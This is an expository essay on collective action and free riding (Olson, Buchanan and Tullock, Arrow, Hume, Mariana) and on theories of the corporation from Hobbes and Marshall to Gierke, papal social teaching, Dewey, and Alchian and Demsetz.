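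### Twenty tokens each

In a standard version of the public goods game, four people each hold 20 tokens and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gives it up.

If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 32. If three contribute and one keeps his tokens, the pot holds 60 and pays 24 to everybody, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. In general, when n people each start with e tokens, person i contributes gᵢ, and each contributed token pays m to every member, person i receives

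payoff = e − gᵢ + m(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Each token that person i contributes changes this payoff by m − 1, here −0.6. The others' contributions do not affect that figure, so keeping everything is the dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

| Others who contribute everything | Payoff from contributing everything | Payoff from keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
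| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Individual and group interests conflict when m is between 1/n and 1. Below 1/n, the group gets back fewer tokens than its members contribute, so nobody should want contributions. Above 1, a person gains by contributing even if nobody else does.

Hume's two neighbours avoid free riding because each can make his own work depend on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when any two people can coordinate on whether they act together, neither can free ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. The arithmetic of free riding is beyond dispute, but it predicts behaviour in laboratory games only if players care about nothing but their tokens, and many players contribute something.

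### Olson's large and small groups

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards each of them separately for taking part, even if they agree unanimously about the common good and how to achieve it. Before the 1960s, many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it, just as a single person pursues his own. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, notes that people soon called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis".

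Olson reasoned by analogy with a competitive market. Wheat farmers would all gain from a higher price, which they could get by growing less. But a farmer who cuts his own crop has no visible effect on the price and is left with less wheat to sell. For the same reason, he will not pay dues to a lobby that campaigns for price supports. Olson argues that the farmer has no reason to fear that others will stop paying if he does, because in a large organisation nobody will notice one missing subscription.

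Olson gives three reasons why group size matters. In a larger group, each person receives a smaller fraction of whatever his effort achieves. Any one member, or small set of members, is also less likely to gain enough from the good to pay for it themselves. And a larger group costs more to organise. The first reason depends on the kind of good. A flood siren, for example, is worth as much to each household after the town doubles in size, because new residents can hear it without making it less useful to others. Olson considered the case of a good so cheap that one member would still pay for it in a group of millions, but he thought such cases had almost no practical importance.

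Some groups do better. Suppose a mill on the river stands to lose £50,000 in a flood, and a wall costs £40,000. The miller will build it alone, and the householders will get it for nothing. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged", and he describes the result as an exploitation of the great by the small. But the miller will stop building when another row of bricks costs more than it saves him, even though it might save the town far more. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough to act alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is helping. Whether they succeed depends on how they bargain. Olson calls large groups "latent" because they have a power they cannot use without selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties given to individuals according to whether they have contributed.

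Taxes backed by penalties are the obvious example. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has supported itself by voluntary dues, despite patriotism, shared culture and everyone's need for law and order. This is good evidence, though a little weaker than it sounds, because citizens who already pay taxes have less reason to contribute voluntarily. Private associations use subtler methods. In *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson describes American farm organisations that deduct dues from the rebates their members receive from cooperatives. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Members may approve of the lobbying, but in Olson's account they join for the other benefits.

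### Choosing a voting rule

People might try to avoid compulsion by agreeing to build the wall only if every household promises to pay. Nobody could then free ride, but Olson notes that each person could refuse to sign until the others bribed him. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this difficulty part of a theory of constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which questions would come to a vote.

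Such a person faces what Buchanan and Tullock call external costs, the harm he suffers from decisions other people make against his interests, and decision-making costs, the time and effort he spends reaching agreement. As the rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity because he can veto anything that would harm him. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then steeply. When a proposal needs every vote, its backers can no longer replace a stubborn voter with a more reasonable one, so each voter can withhold his consent and try to take the whole benefit for himself.

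The best rule is the one with the lowest total. The figures below are invented for a town that must decide on flood defences.

| Share who must agree | Expected cost of being outvoted | Expected cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A quarter | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Just over half | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Three quarters | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 |

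On these figures a householder would choose a three-quarters rule. Suppose that leaving flood defence to private effort would cost her 60. She would then accept public action under a rule of one half or three quarters, but would prefer private effort to a rule of one quarter or unanimity. How much she is willing to hand over to government therefore depends on the voting rule it will use.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out this analysis, concludes that majority rule has no special standing, and that fifty-one per cent is just one of many points on the curve. Different subjects also need different rules. A person who could lose his house will accept a lot of bargaining in return for something close to a veto. Some American towns require near-consensus among neighbouring owners before a zoning board changes the permitted use of a plot. Another chapter,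 *The Costs of Decision-Making*, observes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the costs of bargaining counted.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people with opposed interests can agree on a constitution because, when they choose it, nobody knows whether he will usually be in the majority or the minority, so each has a selfish reason to choose rules that suit an average member. They concede that the argument has little relevance to a society permanently divided into classes or ethnic groups, one of which already dominates, because people there know which side they will be on. They also recognize that people need a rule for choosing the rules, and another for choosing that one, but they set this regress aside by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage.

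Buchanan and Tullock remark that they never had to ask whether a voting rule serves the "common good". For Buchanan, only individuals have preferences. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that he thought only unanimous consent could assure voters that a policy was in everyone's interest. A natural-law theorist may suspect that this account still relies on the common good without using the term. A rule that every member has reason to accept, because it is good for him as a member whatever his later position, comes close to what many natural lawyers mean by the phrase. The two sides still differ about why the rule binds, since Buchanan and Tullock can appeal only to the fact that people would agree to it.

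### Three councillors and Arrow's theorem

Public-choice writers have another reason to doubt that a society's preferences add up to a common good. Suppose three councillors must choose between building a wall, dredging the river and doing nothing. Ada lives on the bank and wants the strongest protection. Ben keeps boats and thinks a wall would cut him off from the water. Cora wants low taxes, but if the town must spend money, she prefers a wall because a dredged river would soon silt up again.

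| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Wall | Dredging | Nothing |
| Ben | Dredging | Nothing | Wall |
| Cora | Nothing | Wall | Dredging |

Suppose three councillors, Ada, Ben and Cora, must choose between building a wall, dredging and doing nothing. Ada and Cora prefer the wall to dredging, Ada and Ben prefer dredging to doing nothing, and Ben and Cora prefer doing nothing to the wall. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the council adopts, two of its three members would rather have something else. The chairman can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If he puts the wall against dredging first, the wall wins and then loses to doing nothing. If he starts with dredging against doing nothing, dredging wins and then loses to the wall.

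A cleverer voting system will not remove the difficulty altogether. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the first version of a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a single consistent ranking for the group. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

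- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because it may not produce a consistent ranking. A points system always produces one, but it breaks the second condition, because a voter who changes her mind only about dredging can reverse the group's ranking of the wall and doing nothing.

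The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who says that an election reveals the will of the people. But it is based only on how people rank the options, not on how much is at stake for each person, so the loss of Ada's home counts the same as a small rise in Cora's taxes. Cycles also disappear when people disagree only over a single question of degree. If the only question is how high to build the wall, and each councillor prefers heights nearer to his or her favourite, the middle councillor's favourite defeats every other height.

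Natural lawyers may also deny that the common good was ever a sum of preferences. Bahmanpour-Khalesi and Sharifzadeh (2023), in *Public Finance or Public Choice*, attribute this view to the scholastics, the philosophers and theologians who taught in medieval and early modern universities. They argue that if all human beings share one true end, Arrow's theorem loses its importance, because people who object to a policy that serves this end are mistaken about where their happiness lies. But Ada, Ben and Cora could agree entirely about what makes a good life and still disagree about the river. Simon and Finnis both based their case for authority on the fact that a community usually has several reasonable plans to choose from. A shared end may exclude some options, such as letting the poorer streets flood, but when three reasonable ones remain, the council still needs a procedure for choosing,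 and that procedure may still produce a cycle.

### Officials as knaves

Economists who studied market failure often assumed that a government would correct it once the right policy was known. Public-choice theorists objected that this treats the government as a benevolent person. They assumed that officials want wealth, power and fame, as other people do, and provide public benefits only when doing so serves those aims. For example, an engineer may recommend a higher wall because it would mean a larger department. On this view, parties choose their ideologies to win the votes of people who have no time to study every policy.

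Hume had already recommended this assumption in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, despite what he wrote about magistrates in the *Treatise*. He argued that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave with no end but private interest. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and gave two explanations. First, he thought men were more honest in private life than in public, because a man who serves his party's interest can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else's. Second, an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest ones. Alexander Hamilton later used Hume's maxim to defend American institutions.

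Hume's main example of the maxim is the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have stripped the king of his remaining powers. Hume thought it held back because the king had so many offices to give away that enough members found it in their interest to support him. His opponents called this corruption, but Hume considered it part of the balance of the constitution.

The case for the individualist model rests partly on its prediction that some groups will fail to organise. In his dictionary entry, Olson notes that no major country has an organisation to which most consumers belong, although consumers everywhere pay more because of laws that favour producers. The unemployed and most taxpayers are also unorganised. Physicians and lawyers usually organise before skilled workers, and skilled workers before the unskilled. If groups simply pursued their common interests, one would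 expect the opposite, since consumers are so numerous. Selective incentives are a looser part of the theory, because an investigator who looks hard enough can find some private benefit in almost any association. Olson himself thought the theory was not particularly useful for religious and charitable groups.

The model also has practical merit. A town that requires two signatures and an outside audit has some protection if its treasurer is a thief and loses little if the treasurer is honest. Without such checks, it is safe only while it has an honest treasurer. If households pay for the wall according to how much property it protects, those by the river cannot vote themselves a benefit at the expense of those on the hill. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that charges of this kind can partly replace a demanding voting rule. The case for these measures assumes only that some people are knaves,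 even if most are not, and that nobody can reliably identify them.

### Who pays for the enforcer?

People who will not contribute to a wall without an enforcer have no obvious reason to contribute to an enforcer. A tax collector benefits every household that wants the wall, whether or not it helped to appoint him, pay him or keep him honest. Providing a tax collector is therefore also a public good, and by the same reasoning nobody will do it.

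Group size matters here too. Suppose someone has to spend 3 tokens to frighten a free rider into contributing 20. In the four-person game, the person who spent the 3 tokens gets 8 back from that contribution, a net gain of 5. In the town of four hundred, where a household gets back only a fortieth of what it puts in, he would get back half a token, a net loss of 2.5.

Olson answers that the first enforcers were conquerors. A conqueror can collect more in taxes from people who have property and some security than from people who have nothing left to take, so he has a selfish reason to establish order. This explains how an enforcer could appear without anybody's agreement. He still needs soldiers, but he can reward those who fight with a share of the plunder, which is a selective incentive. The answer gives much less support to the idea that self-interested people set up government as a device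 of their own, since the conqueror set it up for himself. His subjects also still have to control him, and because that control is a public good, they face the free-rider problem again.

### Patience

A better reply, at least for small groups, is that people who deal with one another repeatedly may not need an enforcer, an objection to Hobbes that Hoekstra considered. Taylor observes that Hobbes in effect treated the prisoner's dilemma as a game played once, while Hume allowed for time and for people's tendency to discount future benefits.

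Suppose two households must rebuild their halves of the wall every year. As in the earlier example, each gets 1 if both build and 0 if neither does, and a household that holds back while the other builds gets 2. Each adopts the policy of building until the other fails to, and then never building again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. A household that always builds gets 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). One that holds back gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards. Building is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ must be at least one half. With the general payoffs T, R and P, for temptation, reward and punishment, the condition is

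δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Patience, δ, also has to reflect how likely the relationship is to last, so a household that may move away next year has a lower δ. If both households know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to build that year, so neither has a reason to build the year before, and so on back to the first year. Patience also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each household expects the other never to build, neither will.

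By the formula, a large town does not need more patience than two neighbours. In the earlier example of four hundred households and a tenfold pot, each household ends with £10 if all give a pound, a single free rider ends with about £10.98, and each household has only its own £1 if all contributions stop. The required δ is about 0.1, so even very impatient people should cooperate. But few people would believe the threat, because the town would have to notice one missing pound in four hundred, and everybody would then have to stop paying for good, leaving 399 honest households without a wall because of one dishonest one. Repeated play therefore explains how Hume's two neighbours manage without a magistrate much better than it explains how a thousand strangers could. Groups of moderate size can sometimes watch their members and penalise them individually, as Ostrom's research on shared resources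 later showed.

### Why people vote

Public-choice theorists expect politicians to behave tolerably because they fear losing votes, yet the theorists' own assumptions make it hard to explain why anyone votes. Suppose that a citizen would gain £10,000 if her party won and that her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a penny to her, so even a short trip to the polling station would outweigh the expected benefit. Olson relies on the same "extreme improbability" to explain why people do not work for their class or group. If it explains why the poor are unorganised, it should also stop them from voting, but millions of them vote.

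A defender can say that people vote out of duty, or because they enjoy taking a side. Both explanations are believable, but if a sense of duty can get people to vote, it might also get them to pay for a wall. A more interesting answer drops the assumption of egoism and keeps the rational-choice model. If a citizen believes that the better party would bring a benefit worth £100 to each of fifty million people, the total is £5 billion, and a one in ten million chance of bringing that about is worth £500. Someone who cares about strangers even a little may have a good reason to spend half an hour voting. This answer can make voting rational, but it somewhat weakens public choice theory, because voters who care about strangers may sometimes elect officials who also care about them.

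### What the scholastics knew about officials

Natural lawyers can object that they already knew, without help from economists, that rulers steal. Rios de Rodríguez (2020) points out in *Juan de Mariana, Public Choice y la constitución fiscal* that Aquinas advised people to arrange a kingdom so that the king, once chosen, has no occasion for tyranny. This advice is about institutions and does not assume that the king will be good. According to Bahmanpour-Khalesi and Sharifzadeh, Aquinas also held that a king who collects taxes but neglects justice must pay the money back.

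In *A Treatise on the Alteration of Money* (1609), the Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana (1536–1624) attacked Philip III's policy, begun in 1603, of stamping copper coins with twice their former value. The crown repeatedly went bankrupt while Philip's chief minister, the Duke of Lerma, made a fortune in office. Mariana fairly presented the case for the policy, including the claim that the king could pay his creditors without harming anyone, but argued that a king does not own his subjects' goods and that power weakens when it exceeds its limits. Bahmanpour-Khalesi and Sharifzadeh quote his complaint about men who enter public service penniless and "grow rich and fat". Mariana wanted officials to declare everything they owned before taking office, as bishops did, and to submit to inspection while they served.

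Lerma took the book personally and, according to Rios de Rodríguez, told Spain's representatives abroad to buy up the copies. In September 1609 armed men broke into the Jesuit house at Toledo and arrested the author, according to the Acton Institute's *Facing inflation alone* (2019). Conflicting modern schools of thought have claimed him. *Liberalism and Catholic Tradition* lists writers who have presented him as a communist, a socialist, an individualist and a libertarian.

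Mariana's example shows that a person can believe government exists by nature for the common good and still want checks on the treasurer, so distrust of officials does not favour either side. Bahmanpour-Khalesi and Sharifzadeh go further and argue that one can accuse a ruler of going astray only if there is a fixed human end from which he strays. But a follower of Buchanan also has a standard, since he can say that Lerma took what no Spaniard would have agreed to give him. The scholastics, however, had no account like Olson's of which groups will capture a government and which it will neglect.

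Mariana thought that rulers who broke divine and natural law should live under the threat of death, but enforcing the law this way invites free riding. A tyrant's death may benefit a whole people, while whoever kills him bears nearly all the risk. When the friar Jacques Clément stabbed Henry III of France in 1589, the king's guards killed him on the spot. An egoist in Clément's position would have left the killing to somebody else, unless he expected a reward in heaven, which would count as a selective incentive.

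## Whether corporations come from nature, from the state or from contract

Olson's medical associations and farm cooperatives own buildings, sign contracts and continue after their founders die. The construction company that pours the flood wall does too, and the town and its church may as well. All of these can be corporations in the legal sense. People have explained corporations, like governments, as natural, as inventions, and as sets of private agreements.

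### What a group gains by incorporating

Suppose thirty residents of the town pool their savings to buy a rescue boat and a shed to keep it in. If they don't incorporate, all thirty own the shed. When one dies, her share may pass to a nephew abroad, and when another moves away, somebody has to draw up papers to transfer his share. If they fail to pay a carpenter, the carpenter may have to sue them all. If they incorporate, the boat society owns the shed, whoever its members are, and the carpenter sues the society.

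In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court counted "immortality" and "individuality" among a corporation's most important features. He meant that a long succession of people can act as one individual, without endlessly conveying property from hand to hand.

Businesses adopted the corporate form late. Chaffee's *The Origins of Corporate Social Responsibility* traces the form to Roman law, which gave hospitals, orphanages, burial societies and towns a legal identity separate from that of their members. In medieval England, towns, universities and religious bodies had charters long before the Crown began granting them to overseas trading companies. After independence, American state legislatures created corporations one at a time, commonly for churches, charities and universities. Later theories of the corporation have to account for these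 bodies as well as companies.

Limited liability is a separate privilege. It means that a shareholder can lose what he paid for his shares but does not have to pay the company's debts. A group can be a corporation without it. In *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes described incorporated companies of merchants in which each member owed outsiders the company's entire debt.

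### Creatures of the state

The concession theory holds that a corporation owes its legal existence and powers to the state. Hobbes applied this view to towns, universities and churches as well as to merchant companies. In his account, the sovereign creates each one by a written grant, and that grant and the ordinary law limit what its assembly may do. If the assembly exceeds those limits, only the members who voted for the decision are responsible for it, so Hobbes advised dissenters to have their objections recorded. A member with a grievance against the corporation must take it to the sovereign's judges, because the corporation is a subject of the sovereign just as he is.

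Hobbes insisted on these limits because an assembly with unlimited power over its members would be a second sovereign. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he wrote that having a great number of corporations is one of the diseases of a state. He called them lesser commonwealths inside a greater one and compared them to worms in a man's entrails.

Hobbes argues convincingly that legal powers come from the state, but his own classification makes it hard to believe that the state creates every organised group. He recognised private bodies that people form without any grant from the sovereign. Families were his example of a lawful one, and he thought fathers had ruled them before there was any commonwealth. His unlawful examples included the "Corporations of Beggars, Theeves and Gipsies", who unite under one representative to organise their begging and stealing. A gang of thieves has no standing in court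 because it lacks the sovereign's permission, but it can choose a leader, divide the takings and recruit new members without a charter.

Marshall gave probably the best-known statement of the concession theory. A corporation, he wrote, is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Because it is a "mere creature of law", it has only the properties its charter gives it, either expressly or as incidental to its existence.

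The case concerned Dartmouth College, which George III had chartered in 1769. In 1815 the trustees removed its president, the founder's son. The New Hampshire legislature then rewrote the charter, raising the number of trustees to twenty-one and letting the state's executive appoint the new ones. It also added a board of overseers, most of whom the executive would choose. The new trustees reappointed the president, and for a time two rival colleges, each with its own students and teachers, claimed to be Dartmouth.

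Although Marshall called a corporation a "mere creature of law", he ruled against the legislature. He held that the charter was a contract between the Crown, the donors and the trustees, that people had given money and land because they relied on it, and that the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. He also held that the charter did not make the college a branch of government. Private people can employ a man to teach without making him a public officer, and Marshall saw no reason why an artificial person employed for the same purpose should become one.

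Legal scholars have long discussed Marshall's two sentences apart from the rest of his opinion. O'Kelley (2021), in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About*, criticises them, and himself, for concentrating on these sentences. He argues that the sentences belong to a larger framework, in which a corporation has the same constitutional rights as a natural person unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Even on a narrower reading, the decision separates two claims that Hobbes treated as one, because it allows that a state can be the source of a corporation's powers and still have no right to take them back when it likes.

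### A name for many people

On the aggregate theory, a corporation is just its members and the agreements that connect them. Economists who describe the firm as a "nexus of contracts" hold a version of this theory. When the boat society decides to buy a new engine, some of the thirty members vote for it and the rest have already agreed to accept the result. The state enforces their promises as it enforces other people's, but this doesn't create the society, just as making someone repay a friend's loan doesn't create the friendship.

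This theory is related to a medieval one. The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, credits Pope Innocent IV with spreading, if not inventing, the doctrine that a corporate body is a fictitious person. Innocent used it to explain why the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter, the body of clergy attached to a cathedral. A chapter was only a name, without a body or a will, so the punishment had to fall on each of its members instead. Dewey separates this fiction theory from the concession theory, though judges often merged them. Innocent's doctrine concerned whether corporations really exist, while someone who accepts the concession theory can think they are real as long as their powers come from the state.

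The aggregate theory works best for a small partnership and has more trouble with outsiders. Hobbes reasoned that a stranger who deals with a company of merchants "can take no notice of their private Lawes", and so may treat its members as individuals, each liable for everything. A bank that lends to the construction company can agree to look only to the company's assets, but a pedestrian run over by one of its lorries has made no such agreement. The shareholders' contracts with one another therefore cannot explain why limited liability would prevent her from claiming against them.

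Another difficulty is that it is hard to say who the members of Dartmouth College are. Marshall pointed out that the donors had parted with their property, that the students were always changing, and that the trustees, on the usual view, had no personal stake in the funds. He still found a contract in the college's founding, but fifty years later there was no group of people whose combined private interests were the same as the college's. The same is true of an old hospital or a parish church.

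### Groups that the law finds already there

Otto Gierke, the German historian and jurist, rejected both the fiction theory and the concession theory. In a summary by the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, which Dewey quotes, Gierke held that a corporate body is "a living organism and a real person" with a will of its own. On this real-entity theory, the law recognises a group that already exists, so the thirty residents became a group when they began to train together and take turns on watch, before they were incorporated.

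Gierke was taking part in a practical dispute, because Germany was drafting its civil code. He defended native German legal traditions against Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a scholar of Roman law who had supported the fiction theory. Dewey notes that much of the interest in the subject in England came from court cases about trade unions and the Free Church of Scotland. Gierke's theory appeals to unions and churches because their members generally believe that they belonged to something before any official approved of it, and would still belong to it if the approval were withdrawn.

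Maitland leaned towards Gierke's view, but some of his own evidence counts against it. He remarked that the groups with the most personality "morally" often have the least legally. A family may be the closest union of feeling and will that most people know, but it is not a legal person. A solicitor, however, can register a company in an afternoon to hold the title to one warehouse. The company can sue, though it has no staff, no meetings and no purpose that anyone is attached to. If courts simply recognised groups that already existed, they would have started with families and refused the warehouse company. Chaffee objects more generally that Gierke's view gives too little weight to the state and to the individuals who run the corporation. The theory of group agency addresses the separate question of whether some groups nonetheless have beliefs and aims that their members lack.

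### The natural right to associate

Natural-law theorists can defend associations against the state without deciding whether a group has a will. *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) that Leo XIII issued in 1891, argues that people cannot manage alone, so the same natural impulse leads them to form both civil society and smaller associations within it. It describes these associations as "lesser and not independent societies", but real ones. Leo was mainly concerned with workers' unions, though he took from Aquinas the example of two or three people who become partners in trade.

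He called such societies private because they aim at their members' advantage, while the state aims at the common good. But he held that people have a natural right to enter them, and that the state exists to protect natural rights. A government that forbids its citizens to associate "contradicts the very principle of its own existence", since it too arises from the human tendency to live in society. He accepted that the state may prevent or dissolve associations whose purposes are plainly bad, unlawful or dangerous.

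A common origin is not enough to prove the point, because a private army also arises from the tendency to band together, and no government undermines itself by disbanding one. Leo's exception covers private armies, but in practice the government will usually judge what is dangerous, as Hobbes would have wanted. They still disagree about the default. Hobbes holds that a private body is unlawful unless the state allows it, while Leo holds that it is lawful unless the state has a good reason to forbid it, and that a law without such a reason does not bind. If an official closes the boat society because he dislikes its chairman, he violates no right that the members have under Hobbes's theory.

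Leo also complained that governments had seized the property of religious communities and taken away their rights as corporate bodies. He argued that this wronged the members, the founders who had given money for a specific purpose, and the people the communities served. Marshall had named much the same parties in the Dartmouth College case, but he protected the college because its charter was a contract. Unlike Leo's argument, his would not help a community that had never had a charter.

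### Subsidiarity

Forty years later, Pius XI set out the principle of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo anno* (1931). He complained that individualism had nearly destroyed a once rich life of associations, leaving only individuals and a state overwhelmed by the tasks those associations had once done. He held that it is unjust to give a larger association work that smaller ones can do, because social activity should help the members of the social body and "never destroy and absorb them". If the boat society needs a new engine, the council may help pay for it but should not take over the boat.

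Pius accepted that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond small associations, and this makes the principle hard to apply. Suppose the society can still do the work, but a county rescue service would reach drowning people two minutes sooner. If "can do" means "can do at all", subsidiarity protects the society even though some people will die who could have been saved. If it means "can do as well", any official who can show better results may absorb the society. A sensible reading lies between the two and gives some weight to what the volunteers gain by looking after their own neighbours.

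Pius wrote that people in the same industry or profession form guilds just as people who live near one another form towns, and that many therefore consider guilds "if not essential, at least natural to civil society". He left the form of guilds to human choice, as Leo had done with governments. He also described a system of state-recognised syndicates in which the authorities banned strikes and settled disputes, and he reported the fear that the state there was replacing free activity instead of assisting it.

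Earlier popes had mostly invoked subsidiarity to protect families and associations from the state. Leo XIV repeats this in the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), but adds that the large economic and technological companies that control data, visibility and access to economic opportunities have replaced the state as the highest level in the digital world. He asks these companies to accept independent checks, be open about their algorithms and give people some means of redress, and he asks states to make rules that secure these things.

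The objection that a company's customers, unlike a government's subjects, can go elsewhere is stronger for a bakery than for a platform on which a shopkeeper's whole trade depends. Hobbes would have recognised the worry about private bodies that act like governments. His remedy was to strengthen the sovereign, while Leo XIV also wants schools, churches and local communities to have a voice.

### Whether a limited-liability company is natural

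The natural right to associate covers partners who trade together, but it doesn't obviously cover their limited liability. If a government repealed limited liability, the partners could still meet, trade and share their profits, so it would not have abolished their association. Pius XI also treated the privilege as the work of legislators. He wrote that laws dividing and limiting the risks of business had led to "the most sordid license", because people hid their frauds behind a joint name and directors betrayed the savers whose money they managed. He was condemning these abuses rather than companies as such.

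Other legal powers are harder to separate from the association that holds them. A state that allowed a church to exist but not to own a chapel, or that broke up its property whenever a trustee died, would leave people little of the right to form one. This is one reason Leo XIII treated the loss of corporate rights as an injustice. The natural-law case is therefore strong for continuity and common property, which most lasting associations need, but much weaker for limited liability, which shifts losses onto strangers. Limited liability may be good policy, since people would otherwise hesitate to invest in a bridge or a railway, but that is an argument from its results rather than from natural law.

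Chaffee proposes that corporations are collaborations between the state and the people who organise, run and own them, and that they achieve things neither could or would achieve alone. This describes the limited-liability company better than any of the three older theories does. He also argues that, because a democratic government represents society, a corporation that depends on that government for its existence must behave in a socially responsible way. Marshall's opinion gives a reason to doubt this, since the government's part in giving a body its powers does not by itself make that body an instrument of the government. Couples also need the state's help to marry, but that does not oblige them to conduct their marriages in a socially responsible way.

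A natural law theorist may look for the firm's obligations in a good that its members share. Yves Simon's moneylender and craftsman shared no such good, and each hoped only for his own profit. Leo XIII described private societies as seeking the advantage of their associates, which would fit even these two men's arrangement. Pius XI, by contrast, wrote that work bears fruit only when mind, materials and labour form "as it were a single whole", and that employers and employees are united in producing goods and services. He therefore recommended that firms give workers some share in ownership, management or profits.

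On this view, the common good of the construction company lies at least partly in building sound walls together. Suppose the company pays excellent wages and dividends but knowingly builds walls that will leak after ten years. Someone who sees the company only as a set of contracts can say that it has cheated its customers. The natural lawyer can add that the masons have lost something too, since they have spent their working lives on bad walls. This is plausible for masons and engineers but less so for a shareholder who holds the stock for a few hours, so a large company may contain a community of work that doesn't include everyone in the company.

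### Dewey's argument

Dewey thought it a mistake to ask what a corporation really is before deciding what rights it should have. In law, he argued, "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, namely a unit that bears rights and duties. A lawyer can call a company a person without implying that it has a soul, just as a wine merchant can call a wine dry without implying that it resembles a dry solid. Dewey proposed to define a legal person by consequences. It makes sense to give rights and duties to people and companies because doing so changes how they behave, whereas trees would behave the same way regardless.

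He argued from history that each theory had served opposite ends. Some people ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them liable for damage, and others did so to raise the unions' dignity and resist outside control. Opponents of unions denied that personality to hinder collective bargaining, but the denial could also protect a union's funds, because its members had no separate property for a court to seize. In writing about the state, opposite theories served the same end. The French jurist Léon Duguit denied that the state is a person and the English political theorist Ernest Barker affirmed it, yet both wanted to make it answer for its officials' wrongs.

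In *Citizens United* (2010) the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent spending in elections. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014) it let a chain of craft shops refuse, because of its owners' religious objections, to pay for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. O'Kelley notes that dissenting judges cited Marshall in both cases. Justice Stevens used the "artificial being" passage as evidence that the framers of the Constitution did not mean to give corporations freedom of speech, and Justice Ginsburg used the passage's first sentence against a religious exemption for a business. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, cites the same passage to show that corporations are legal persons with some of the rights of natural ones. Dartmouth Library records both uses of the case.

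The theories themselves are as flexible as the quotation. Either side in *Hobby Lobby* could have argued from any of them.

| Theory | A reason to grant the exemption | A reason to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | The state chartered the company for any lawful purpose, which may include living by a faith | The state may attach conditions to what it creates |
| Aggregate | The company is its owners, who keep their religious rights when they trade together | The company is also its employees, who have other beliefs |
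| Real entity | A group can have commitments of its own, as a church does | A company distinct from its owners does not share their faith merely because they hold it |

Dewey was right that none of these theories decides the case. To choose between the columns, a judge has to ask how the exemption would affect the owners and the employees, and which effect matters more. Dewey's argument is weaker against Leo XIII, who started from what individuals need and what a government owes them rather than from the nature of corporations. Anyone who looks at consequences, as Dewey advised, will also need a view of what is good for people. But the natural right to associate does not settle *Hobby Lobby* either, because the employees have claims of their own.

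Dewey agreed with the jurist A. V. Dicey that when twenty or two thousand people bind themselves to act together, they create a body that differs, "by no fiction of law", from the individuals in it. But he could not see why that should decide whether to call the body a person.

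## Whether a corporation can be reduced to its members

Dewey could leave the nature of the group open because he only wanted to know how courts should treat it. The group's nature matters more in the dispute between natural-law theorists and individualists. To say that the construction company reduces to its members is to say that we know everything about it once we know what its owners, managers and masons want, believe and have promised one another. Economists have worked this idea out most fully for business firms.

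### Shirking and the person who watches

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that an employer has any special authority over employees. They thought an employer's power was much like that of a customer, who can "fire" his grocer by shopping elsewhere. Instead of authority, they used team production to explain why people work in firms. In team production, the result is not the sum of separate products. If two men lift heavy crates into a lorry together, nobody can tell from the loaded lorry how hard either of them lifted.

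Suppose four masons share equally whatever they earn from a wall. An hour's hard work by one of them adds £40 to the takings, and he would want at least £15 for the effort. He receives only £10 of the £40, so he does not work hard. The others reason the same way, although each would be £25 better off if all four worked hard. They could pay someone to watch them and dismiss idlers, but a watcher on a fixed wage may be idle too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that she pay the masons agreed wages and keep whatever is left, so that if her attention adds £40 to the takings, she receives all of it. She also needs the right to change the team and to sell her position. These arrangements make her the owner of an ordinary firm, formed through self-interest alone.

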